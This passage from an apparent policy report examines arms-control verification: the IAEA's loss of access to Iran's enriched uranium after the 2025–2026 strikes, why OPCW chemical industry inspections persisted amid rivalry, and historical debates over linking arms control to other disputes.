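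On May 8, 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, which had never gone to the Senate as a treaty. Iran kept its commitments for another year and then dropped them step by step. On February 23, 2021, it stopped implementing the rest, including the Additional Protocol.

Under a stopgap arrangement with the agency, some cameras kept running after that date, but Iran kept the recordings. Inspectors could still have reconstructed what happened if Iran had later handed over complete recordings. In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the deal, so even a complete set of the earlier recordings would not have covered the period after the removal.

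In September 2023, Iran also withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Two years later, the agency still had 122 inspectors whom Iran had accepted, so it did not lack people, but it had lost some of those who knew the enrichment plants best. A newcomer is less likely to notice that something in a plant has changed.

The IAEA report lists when the agency last verified each of the deal's commitments, and some of the dates are more than four years apart:

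| Subject of inspection | Most recent verification |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production plant | February 2021 |
| Online enrichment monitors | June 2022 |
| Uranium stocks | May 17, 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | June 10, 2025 |

Ordinary safeguards therefore continued until days before the war. The agency knew that Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three operating enrichment plants, but not how many others Iran had made.

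### The uranium stockpile on June 13, 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the Israeli attacks began. Many news reports still repeat this number, but it is not a current inventory.

The agency based the estimate on Iran's declarations, IAEA inspections up to June 12 and the plants' past output. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms.

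The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The unverified 8 kilograms contained less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of that amount. Since the attacks, the agency has been unable to verify any of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

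If inspectors returned to the bombed sites, they would need a declaration from Iran to make sense of what they found. If Iran showed them, hypothetically, 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, the missing 140.9 kilograms would contain enough uranium-235 for more than three nuclear bombs. The bombing might have destroyed the missing material or buried it under a collapsed hall, or Iran might have moved it or enriched it further. Inspectors could sample the rubble and compare Iran's account with satellite images, but some of the loss might remain unexplained even if Iran were telling the truth.

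The agency also cannot rule out that Iran has an undeclared plant with centrifuges made since 2021. It therefore cannot say with confidence how quickly Iran could turn any surviving uranium into material for a weapon. This breakout time is what other governments most want to know.

Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium remains at one site. This is much less certain than a measurement, because satellite images cannot show how much uranium is inside a tunnel.

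The agency also lost a chance to see a new enrichment plant. On June 12, 2025, Iran announced that it intended to establish one at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it on June 13, but the attacks began that morning. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

### The Cairo arrangement

Iran agreed to the halt in inspections when the attacks began, but its suspension law of July 2 made any further cooperation depend on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied that a national law could create obligations within Iran but not for the agency (IAEA, 2025).

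The September edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes new terms that Iran proposed in August. The agency would request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. Iran would report on the damaged sites within a month of a final arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate access to them.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a different arrangement in Cairo on September 9. According to the November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency would keep giving advance notice of inspections at undamaged sites, as the safeguards agreement already required, and Iran would report on the damaged sites "at the earliest possible time". The arrangement preserved the agency's existing rights, which Iran's draft would have weakened, but set no deadline for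 Iran's report.

Within two days, the agency had notified Iran of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. Iran at first allowed inspectors into only one facility, the Tehran Research Reactor. After the agency complained in October, inspectors made seven visits to four facilities in Tehran and three to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo arrangement. This is too strong for the undamaged sites but accurate for the damaged ones, which Iran neither reported on nor opened to inspectors.

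United Nations sanctions returned in late September. JNS reported that on October 20 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran had canceled the arrangement. But on November 12 the agency said Iran had not officially notified it. Iran did so on November 20, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium.

Even then, access did not end at once. By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency was gradually rebuilding its records at these sites, but they did not hold the material that concerned it most.

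### A second war and referral to the Security Council

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, and images showed a damaged structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Inspectors nevertheless visited Bushehr in the first three days of June.

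That month, the agency's board told Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors check it. On September 9, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12, 2025, the day before the first attacks, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The referral therefore rested on both this older dispute and Iran's refusal to let inspectors in after the bombing.

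The referral has not given inspectors access to the bombed sites again. Russia and China can veto any Security Council action, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The board could find Iran in breach despite Iran's objection, but it still needs Iran, or governments with enough influence over Iran, to restore access.

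The UK government (2026) told the board in September that Iran had allowed no inspections anywhere since the board's June resolution. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October, according to Tabnak's Persian text of the agency's November report. They checked the plant's nuclear material and prepared to verify spent fuel before Iran moves it to a new dry storage facility, which it expects to do in 2027. Iran did not give them access to any other facility.

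Bushehr is probably the easiest site for Iran to open. Iran needs the agency's equipment there for the transfer of the spent fuel, and a visit to a well-known power reactor reveals little about the enrichment program. In the earlier inequality, the benefit of access (B) is therefore relatively high and the possible loss (L) is low. Because the visits reveal little about enrichment, other governments also learn little from them about the risk of a bomb.

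### What the agency can now conclude

The agency can still describe in detail what Iran had declared by June 2025. It can also account for the material at Bushehr and use commercial satellite images to watch for damage and activity elsewhere. In its reports of June and November 2026, it said that it could not verify:

- the amount, enrichment level or location of Iran's enriched uranium;
- how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether it is still making them;
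- whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium;
- whether Iran has diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use.

The last item is not a finding that Iran has diverted material. Iran's ambassador to the agency told the board that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). But the agency needs access to detect a diversion, so the lack of a finding since June 2025 is weak evidence that none has happened.

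The delay also far exceeds the agency's own target, which is to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By mid-November 2026, the agency had not checked the stock in the 17 months since the attacks.

### Whether inspections could help an attacker

One of Iran's most serious objections to readmitting inspectors is that their findings could guide further attacks. Iran usually states this more vaguely in its formal letters. On February 2, 2026, for example, it told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while threats continued. Less than a week after the American strikes of June 2025, Araghchi had accused Grossi of malign intent for asking to visit the bombed sites, Radio Farda reported.

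Iran has good reason to worry about the information it is being asked to provide. The attackers already knew where Iran's main plants were, but they may not know which equipment survived or where Iran has put its uranium. An honest declaration would reveal both. The board has asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and these reports also go to the Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. The agency released its June 2026 report to the public six days after completing it. Even a report that named only the building holding the uranium could be enough for an air strike.

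Inspectors probably deepened Iranian suspicion shortly before the first war. At the end of an inspection of Fordow on May 14, 2025, they kept some pages describing the plant's interior and took them to Vienna. The agency returned the pages on May 26 and expressed regret, but said that the pages did not compromise the plant's security and that the inspectors had not breached confidentiality. The United States bombed Fordow less than a month later, and in August Iran withdrew its approval of the two inspectors. The timing does not prove a connection, and the Americans had watched the plant for years and had many other ways to study it. Najafi gave the board no example of inspection data reaching an attacker.

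Keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites did not protect Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, after Iran had told the agency nothing about those sites for eight months. Secrecy may have saved some uranium from destruction, but it also left the attackers free to assume the worst about what Iran was doing with it. Fear of being targeted is a poor reason to keep inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor, because its location is well known and inspectors had visited it several times since the first war.

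In September 2026, Najafi relied more on safety and legal arguments. He said that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the agency had been the first to stop inspections. He cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers obligations that have become impossible to perform, and Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The United States used the Article 62 ground when it suspended the CFE Treaty.

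This argument has some force for a collapsed enrichment hall during a war, but much less for undamaged laboratories that Iran opened to inspectors between the wars, or for Bushehr, where inspections resumed within weeks of a reported attack. Danger to inspectors also does not explain why Iran has sent no written report on its uranium, since inspectors would not have to enter a bombed building to read it. The fear of targeting is a better explanation, because the report would reveal where the uranium is. Najafi also told the board that Iran had not suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law.

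Grossi answered in a letter of February 3, 2026, that Iran could not make its required cooperation conditional on the end of "perceived threats". He has also offered to adapt inspection procedures to Iran's security concerns. In October, he told the Security Council that inspectors had been available to return "for many months now", according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. In the November report, he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return, according to an AFP story in Arab News.

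Western governments have mostly stressed Iran's legal duty. Britain said in its statement that the board had given Iran extra time for more than a year without getting better cooperation. The American ambassador to the agency, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said that safeguards obligations "are not optional", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

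Grossi and the Western governments have the stronger legal case, but that does little to reduce the danger Iran sees. Two of the countries that most want to know where the uranium is have bombed Iran twice, and in November Iran complained that Trump was still publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. Even if the agency promises to handle information carefully, it cannot promise that its member states will not attack. Iran has said it would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, which could reduce the risk of attack in a way that new inspection procedures cannot.

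The two governments briefly had an outline of such an agreement. On June 17, 2026, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what to do with the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Inspectors would have had to learn where the uranium was, but that information would have been much less useful to an attacker once Iran had diluted the uranium. Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8.

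## Why chemical industry inspections outlasted rivalry

Between the two wars, Iran readmitted inspectors to laboratories and a power reactor that had little to do with a possible bomb. Most inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are at similarly unremarkable commercial plants, which make products such as pesticides or drug ingredients. The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Its plant inspections have continued while members accused one another of poisonings, gas attacks and spying on the OPCW itself.

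Nearly all chemical industry inspections are routine, meaning that a rule or a random selection triggers them and nobody is accused. A government that admits one concedes nothing, because its rivals have to admit the same inspectors under the same rule.

### How the OPCW chooses and inspects a plant

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their danger as weapons and their use in industry. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and toxins such as ricin, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that factories use in bulk, such as phosgene.

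Another category covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any of the lists, because some of their equipment could also make chemical weapons. Governments must declare a plant that made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in these weapons.

Governments send the OPCW these declarations every year. It selects Schedule 2 plants partly by risk, and it selects Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants at random, with lower odds for some sites it has already visited. Figures from OPCW (2025) show how rarely most plants receive a visit:

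| Type of site | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Under the convention's Verification Annex, a Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 and other plants get 120 hours' notice of an inspection lasting up to 24 hours, unless the host agrees to a longer one. For Schedule 1 sites, and usually for Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW and the host government sign a facility agreement that settles in advance what inspectors may see and how they will work.

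At the plant, staff brief the inspectors, who then tour the relevant equipment and compare records with the declaration. They also check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The host's representatives take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and usually take the samples too. Sampling is uncommon. Inspectors used it on 6 of their 200 industry visits in 2024 and on none in 2021 or 2022.

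### The number of inspections

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The agency carried out 200 in 2025, across 39 countries, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

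The agency completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, as OPCW (2015) announced. Adding the yearly totals from 2016 onward gives at least 4,882 by the end of 2025.

Unlike New START's inspections, these visits recovered after the pandemic, and the OPCW doubled their number in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

The OPCW publishes its totals for these visits by type of plant, not by country, so they do not show how many took place in the United States or Russia. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 710 OPCW inspections of all kinds by March 2025, a figure that appears to include visits to weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War.

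Other visits show that inspectors still enter the United States and Russia. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they checked the disposal of weapons waste at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky and visited a former chemical weapons factory in Russia that is now in civilian use. The Russian visit was not an industry inspection, but it also followed from a standing rule that the OPCW keep checking converted factories.

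### The disputes of the same years

In March 2018, a Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In April, while the OPCW was working on the case, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the agency's headquarters in The Hague. The OPCW still carried out all 241 industry inspections that year.

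In 2020 the OPCW confirmed that a similar nerve agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He survived the poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that they had found another toxin, epibatidine, in samples from his remains.

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council in November 2023, when it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It has lost every election since, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). The UK government argued in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) that a state that breaches the convention should not help decide how others implement it.

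Russian officials have been just as harsh about the agency. In 2025, Russia's representative told the Security Council that there could be "no talk of trust" in the OPCW's work, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Yet that July, Russia asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the agency's experts help a member examine evidence. Russia therefore still found the agency useful, or at least thought its findings would influence others.

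After losing its council seat, Russia also had no practical way to retaliate against routine inspections except to refuse them. The council does not vote on each visit, and Russia must admit inspectors whether or not it has a seat.

### Why governments kept admitting inspectors

Because an international agency does the inspecting, Russia cannot complain, as it did about New START, that its own inspectors are unable to fly to the United States. But using an agency does not guarantee access. Iran has kept the IAEA away from the sites that matter most, and Syria admitted one OPCW team while refusing another. Throughout 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government denied access to the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks. In November, a few weeks before the government fell, it admitted other OPCW inspectors to Barzah and Jamrayah, two sites of its military research center, for the eleventh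 round of such visits.

The Executive Council had ordered the visits to Barzah and Jamrayah in 2016 because of doubts about Syria's declaration, so they were not fully routine. They also fell behind the schedule of two rounds a year, which would have made about sixteen rounds. However, they took place under a standing rule, and Syria could admit the inspectors without cooperating with a finding of guilt. An agency's visits therefore seem to last longer when they don't follow from a new accusation.

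The chemical industry's part in writing the rules is a weaker explanation, because companies cannot keep inspections going if their government decides to stop them. Industry support did help establish the inspections. Companies hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, and a UK government guide for inspected plants describes "intensive consultations" with British industry before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. This involvement probably made the procedures easier for plants to follow. By contrast, American drug companies opposed routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

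The convention also penalizes countries that stay outside it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they need a certificate of peaceful use before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to them. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, according to *The OPCW’s never-ending fight to eliminate chemical weapons*, an article in the chemistry magazine C&EN.

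These penalties are smaller than they first appear. The outright ban covers only Schedule 2 chemicals, and in 2023 members reported trading about 9,300 tonnes of those, compared with about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Seven members still exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three of the non-members. The penalties also apply automatically only to countries outside the convention, so a member that obstructs inspectors can keep trading unless the other members agree on measures against it. Trade restrictions therefore give governments a reason to join the convention and stay in it, but less reason to admit a particular inspection team.

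Protecting business secrets matters more during the visit itself. Managed access lets plants cover equipment and withhold unrelated records. Owners of private data centers would also want this safeguard. The OPCW classifies the information it receives, and a separate commission handles disputes over breaches of confidentiality. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy director-general called the agency's rules for handling such information "stringent".

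The OPCW can keep a secret for a long time. Eight countries declared chemical weapons and destroyed them under its supervision, and its reports still call one only "a State Party" at that government's request. But attempts to steal its information continue. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. Members kept admitting inspectors after the 2018 hacking attempt, so they may not have been relying on perfect secrecy.

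Governments could tolerate some leaks because most of these plants contain little that would help an enemy. In the earlier inequality, B > p × L, Russia's p may be high, because it may believe that the OPCW would pass information to its rivals. But if a visit to a fertilizer plant reveals nothing of military value, L is close to zero and p hardly matters. A government that turns inspectors away from an ordinary factory also invites suspicion that it is hiding something there. Low stakes can therefore explain, better than the other explanations can, why Russia admits inspectors from an agency it says it does not trust.

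### Whether anyone cheats at the inspected plants

If the inspections have lasted because little is at stake, that may be because inspectors visit sites where nobody is cheating. The 2024 results are consistent with this. Inspectors recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance at the 200 industrial sites. They found issues needing further attention at 11 sites and asked for more information in the declarations for 108, but these were mostly record-keeping problems.

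The serious cases came from outside the chemical industry. In September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes. The Salisbury nerve agent attack followed less than six months later. A few grams of nerve agent from a small laboratory would be enough for an assassination, and factory inspections, however frequent, are unlikely to find them.

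Syria hid a much larger program than it first declared. OPCW experts found gaps in the declaration and, over years of questioning, got Syria to add a production plant, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. The full extent began to emerge only after Assad fell in December 2024. The agency now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved. In June 2026, the new Syrian authorities declared further facilities, munitions and storage sites, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Political change opened these places to inspectors, as it had opened Soviet missile factories in the 1980s.

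However, inspecting civilian plants can deter cheating even if inspectors never find any. A country that wants chemical weapons on a military scale needs large amounts of ingredients, and its existing factories are the cheapest place to make them. If inspectors might visit those factories, the government has to build a secret plant or risk exposure. A secret plant costs more, and intelligence agencies may discover it.

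Inspections probably do deter cheating, but only weakly at the plants visited least often. A site with a 3 percent chance of inspection each year has only about a 26 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and inspectors who do visit may not take samples. Routine inspection is therefore better at keeping a large civilian industry out of weapons production for decades than at exposing a government that has decided to cheat.

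### Challenge inspections and American law

To catch secret cheating, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, despite the accusations over Salisbury, Syria and Ukraine. A government that requests one must name a site, which may reveal how it learned about the place. The host can then keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. If they find nothing, the accused government can say the OPCW has cleared it.

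Governments have preferred requests that do not require the accused state's cooperation. Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury, and Germany asked it to test samples after Navalny's first poisoning. By March 2026, the agency had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine, where it confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas the convention forbids in warfare. Inspectors on such visits can identify the chemical used, but they cannot search the suspected laboratory to find out where it came from.

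Leaving the challenge procedure unused may have helped routine inspections survive. If rivals had begun demanding access to each other's military laboratories, they might have started obstructing ordinary visits in return. This is hard to test, since no government has used the procedure. The procedure also offers little deterrence, because for almost thirty years potential cheaters have seen governments choose not to use it.

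The United States weakened the system further when Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. It also forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories and requires officials to get a warrant if a plant's owner does not consent to a visit. These limits reassured senators and companies, and routine inspections of American plants went ahead. But another country could copy the national security exception and use it to keep inspectors out of the sites that most need inspecting.

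### Money and physical danger

The pandemic disrupted routine inspections more than governments' refusals have, and unpaid dues may cause the next serious interruption. In November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that the OPCW was missing about €20 million, a quarter of its annual budget. It had already spent an €8 million reserve. She asked all divisions to pause operational work from December 1, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), published by Russia's Kommersant, quoted her warning that planned operations would have to stop from January 1 if members did not pay their arrears very soon.

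The United States, the largest contributor, had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million share for 2026 by October, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The unpaid part would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Dallafior specifically mentioned training and trips to Syria when she described the pause, but an instruction to all divisions would seem to cover the industry inspectors too. A large contributor can therefore interrupt inspections everywhere without refusing them at its own plants.

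War and travel costs also threaten inspections. In March, the OPCW warned that worsening security, rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the year's industry inspections. Mehr News Agency's *US attacks damaged 111 petrochemical, medical sites in Iran* reports that Iran later told the Executive Council that American attacks had damaged 111 petrochemical and pharmaceutical sites and affected its implementation of the convention.

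## Linking arms control to other disputes or keeping it separate

Governments kept admitting chemical inspectors while they accused one another of poisonings and espionage. Diplomats call this compartmentalization, keeping arms control going whatever happens in other disputes. The opposite policy, linkage, makes cooperation on arms control depend on conduct in another dispute. NATO governments used linkage when they refused to ratify the adapted CFE Treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Putin used it when he demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would resume New START.

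A link can arise in three ways:

- Bargaining: A government withholds arms control until the other side changes its conduct elsewhere. The other side can end the link by meeting the demand.
- Punishment: A government stops cooperating because of something the other side has already done. This may discourage a repetition, but the other side often cannot undo the offense.
- Domestic anger: Voters and legislators turn against an agreement because of the other side's conduct, although their own government still wants it.

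A state that stops cooperating because the other side broke the same agreement is not linking arms control to another dispute. When the United States withheld New START data after Russia had withheld its own, it was responding to a breach of the treaty, regardless of its views on the war in Ukraine.

### The case for each policy

Richard Nixon made the case for linkage in a letter to his defense secretary on February 4, 1969, two weeks after he became president. He argued that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long (the letter is published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). The previous administration had tried to insulate agreements with Moscow from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might work for cultural or scientific exchanges, but not for the most important issues.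 He recalled that when the Soviet ambassador asked to see President Johnson in August 1968, Johnson received him quickly, expecting to set a summit date, but the ambassador had come to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave reporters a fuller argument two days after the letter. He said political disputes had raised the danger of war many times in the previous 20 years, but it would be hard to name an incident in which the balance of arms had. An arms agreement that does not address those disputes therefore does little to prevent war. It may even make war more likely, because governments that feel protected by the agreement can take more risks. Kissinger feared that arms control would become "a safety valve to make political conflict safer rather than eliminate political conflict".

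Keeping arms control separate also gives up leverage. If a rival badly wants an arms agreement, a government that promises to sign regardless of the rival's conduct gets no concessions in other disputes in return. But the leverage exists only if the rival values the agreement more than what it would have to give up, and believes the threat to withhold it. *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It from Detente*, an April 1978 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, questioned whether anyone would believe an American threat to abandon the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Both superpowers wanted the talks to succeed, so abandoning them would be to "cut off our nose to spite our face".

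The main argument for keeping arms control separate is that limits and inspections matter most when war is most likely. Friendly states have little need to count each other's missiles. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, praised earlier leaders for choosing transparency "especially during times of tension". Linkage ends that transparency when a crisis begins, and each additional link creates another way to lose it. Suppose two rivals have three disputes, each with an independent 10 percent chance a year of becoming a crisis. If a crisis in any of them ends inspections, inspections have about a 4 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9³⁰). If the rivals link inspections to only one dispute, the chance is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰).

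Supporters of separation can accept Kissinger's point that arms control makes political conflict safer, since they would rather the conflict be safe if it is going to continue anyway. They disagree with him about whether safer conflict leads to more conflict, and Soviet conduct offers little evidence that it does. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, before there were any limits on strategic weapons, and Afghanistan in 1979, six months after signing a treaty on them. The state of arms control does not seem to have affected either decision much.

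### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to help end the Vietnam War and calm the Middle East. In his letter, he said that the timing of strategic arms talks should depend partly on progress on both, and that the United States should keep the option of holding no talks. A U.S. State Department record shows that an American official told a Soviet contact the administration wanted "more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East" before committing itself. Yet on February 19, Nixon told congressional leaders that progress on one subject was not "a condition" of progress on the other. He repeated this to French president Charles de Gaulle, but also objected to an arms agreement without political progress because it would create "a sort of euphoria of peace".

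This ambiguity was a problem because a government can hardly meet a demand it does not understand. After a meeting with the Soviet ambassador that month, the American diplomat Malcolm Toon judged that Soviet officials were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the Office of the Historian's *11. Editorial Note*.

The talks opened in November 1969, with no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. In 1972 they produced a five-year freeze on certain offensive weapons and a treaty of unlimited duration restricting missile defenses, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Nixon did get progress in Europe, where the four powers occupying Berlin reached an agreement on the city in 1971. Linkage may have helped, although West Germany's own opening to the East did much to bring it about.

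In the end, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to keep the issues separate. On May 8, 1972, Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbors. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still received him in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the arms agreements. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States, defended this approach as a general principle in a 1978 article that FAS reprinted. He argued that the two countries had improved their relations by seeking agreement on the main problems during the Vietnam War, and that they would have remained on the brink of a cold war if they had waited for every political storm to pass.

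Kissinger tried linkage again in Moscow in 1976, offering progress on arms control if Soviet-backed Cuban troops withdrew from Angola. Brezhnev told reporters he had no questions about Angola, since it was "not my country". Kissinger later admitted he knew he "had no bargaining cards".

### Carter and the Horn of Africa

President Jimmy Carter faced a similar problem in 1978, when the Soviet Union was arming Ethiopia against a Somali invasion and Cuban troops were fighting there. Carter (1978), in *The President's News Conference*, said on March 2 that the arms talks were continuing and that his government had no policy of linking them to events in Africa. "We don't initiate the linkage," he said, but he warned that Soviet conduct would make a treaty harder to ratify.

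Carter publicly described the link between SALT and other disputes as a result of domestic anger, but in private he also used it to bargain. In April he instructed Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to tell Moscow that "détente cannot be compartmentalized", according to the Office of the Historian's *199. Editorial Note*. Vance was to negotiate SALT "on its own terms" but explain that the United States could not pursue it in isolation from the rest of its relationship with Moscow.

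FAS argued that such warnings were self-fulfilling, because a president who predicts that the Senate will reject a treaty over Ethiopia gives senators a respectable reason to reject it. Arbatov made a similar point from Moscow, writing that a government helps shape the political atmosphere it complains about. This is a fair criticism of Carter's warnings, but a limited one, because senators could also follow events in Africa for themselves.

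FAS also observed that governments deny linkage when their position is strong and invoke it when they have no better answer. When Carter wrote to the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, Washington insisted that human rights had nothing to do with SALT, while Moscow said they affected détente. A year later, when large quantities of Soviet weapons were arriving in Ethiopia, each side had largely adopted the other's earlier argument. FAS suggested that Carter weaken the link by no longer presenting SALT as part of a friendlier relationship and by seeking ratification of any treaty in a businesslike way, without bear hugs or summits. Senators could then vote for limits on Soviet missiles without seeming to approve of Soviet policy in Africa.

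### SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

Carter and Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, so the talks had survived the dispute over Ethiopia. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. Powell (1980), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, said that the president still thought ratification was in the national interest but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time".

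The delay was partly a punishment and partly a response to anger at home, and it is hard to tell how much the invasion changed. A press report from that day, in the CIA's online reading room, described disagreement over whether the treaty was already moribund. Reagan, who disliked the treaty and so had reason to say this, said in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) that it had been "clearly headed for defeat" before Carter's request. Carter wrote in January 1981, in *United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Message to the Congress* (The American Presidency Project), that he had intended to take the treaty up again. He lost the 1980 election before he could, and the Senate never voted on it.

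Even so, both governments pledged to follow the unratified treaty. In 1982, Reagan promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985, his administration dismantled a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, as newer ones entered service. American officials accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including deploying a forbidden type of missile, but the main numerical limits remained in place through more than six years of war in Afghanistan.

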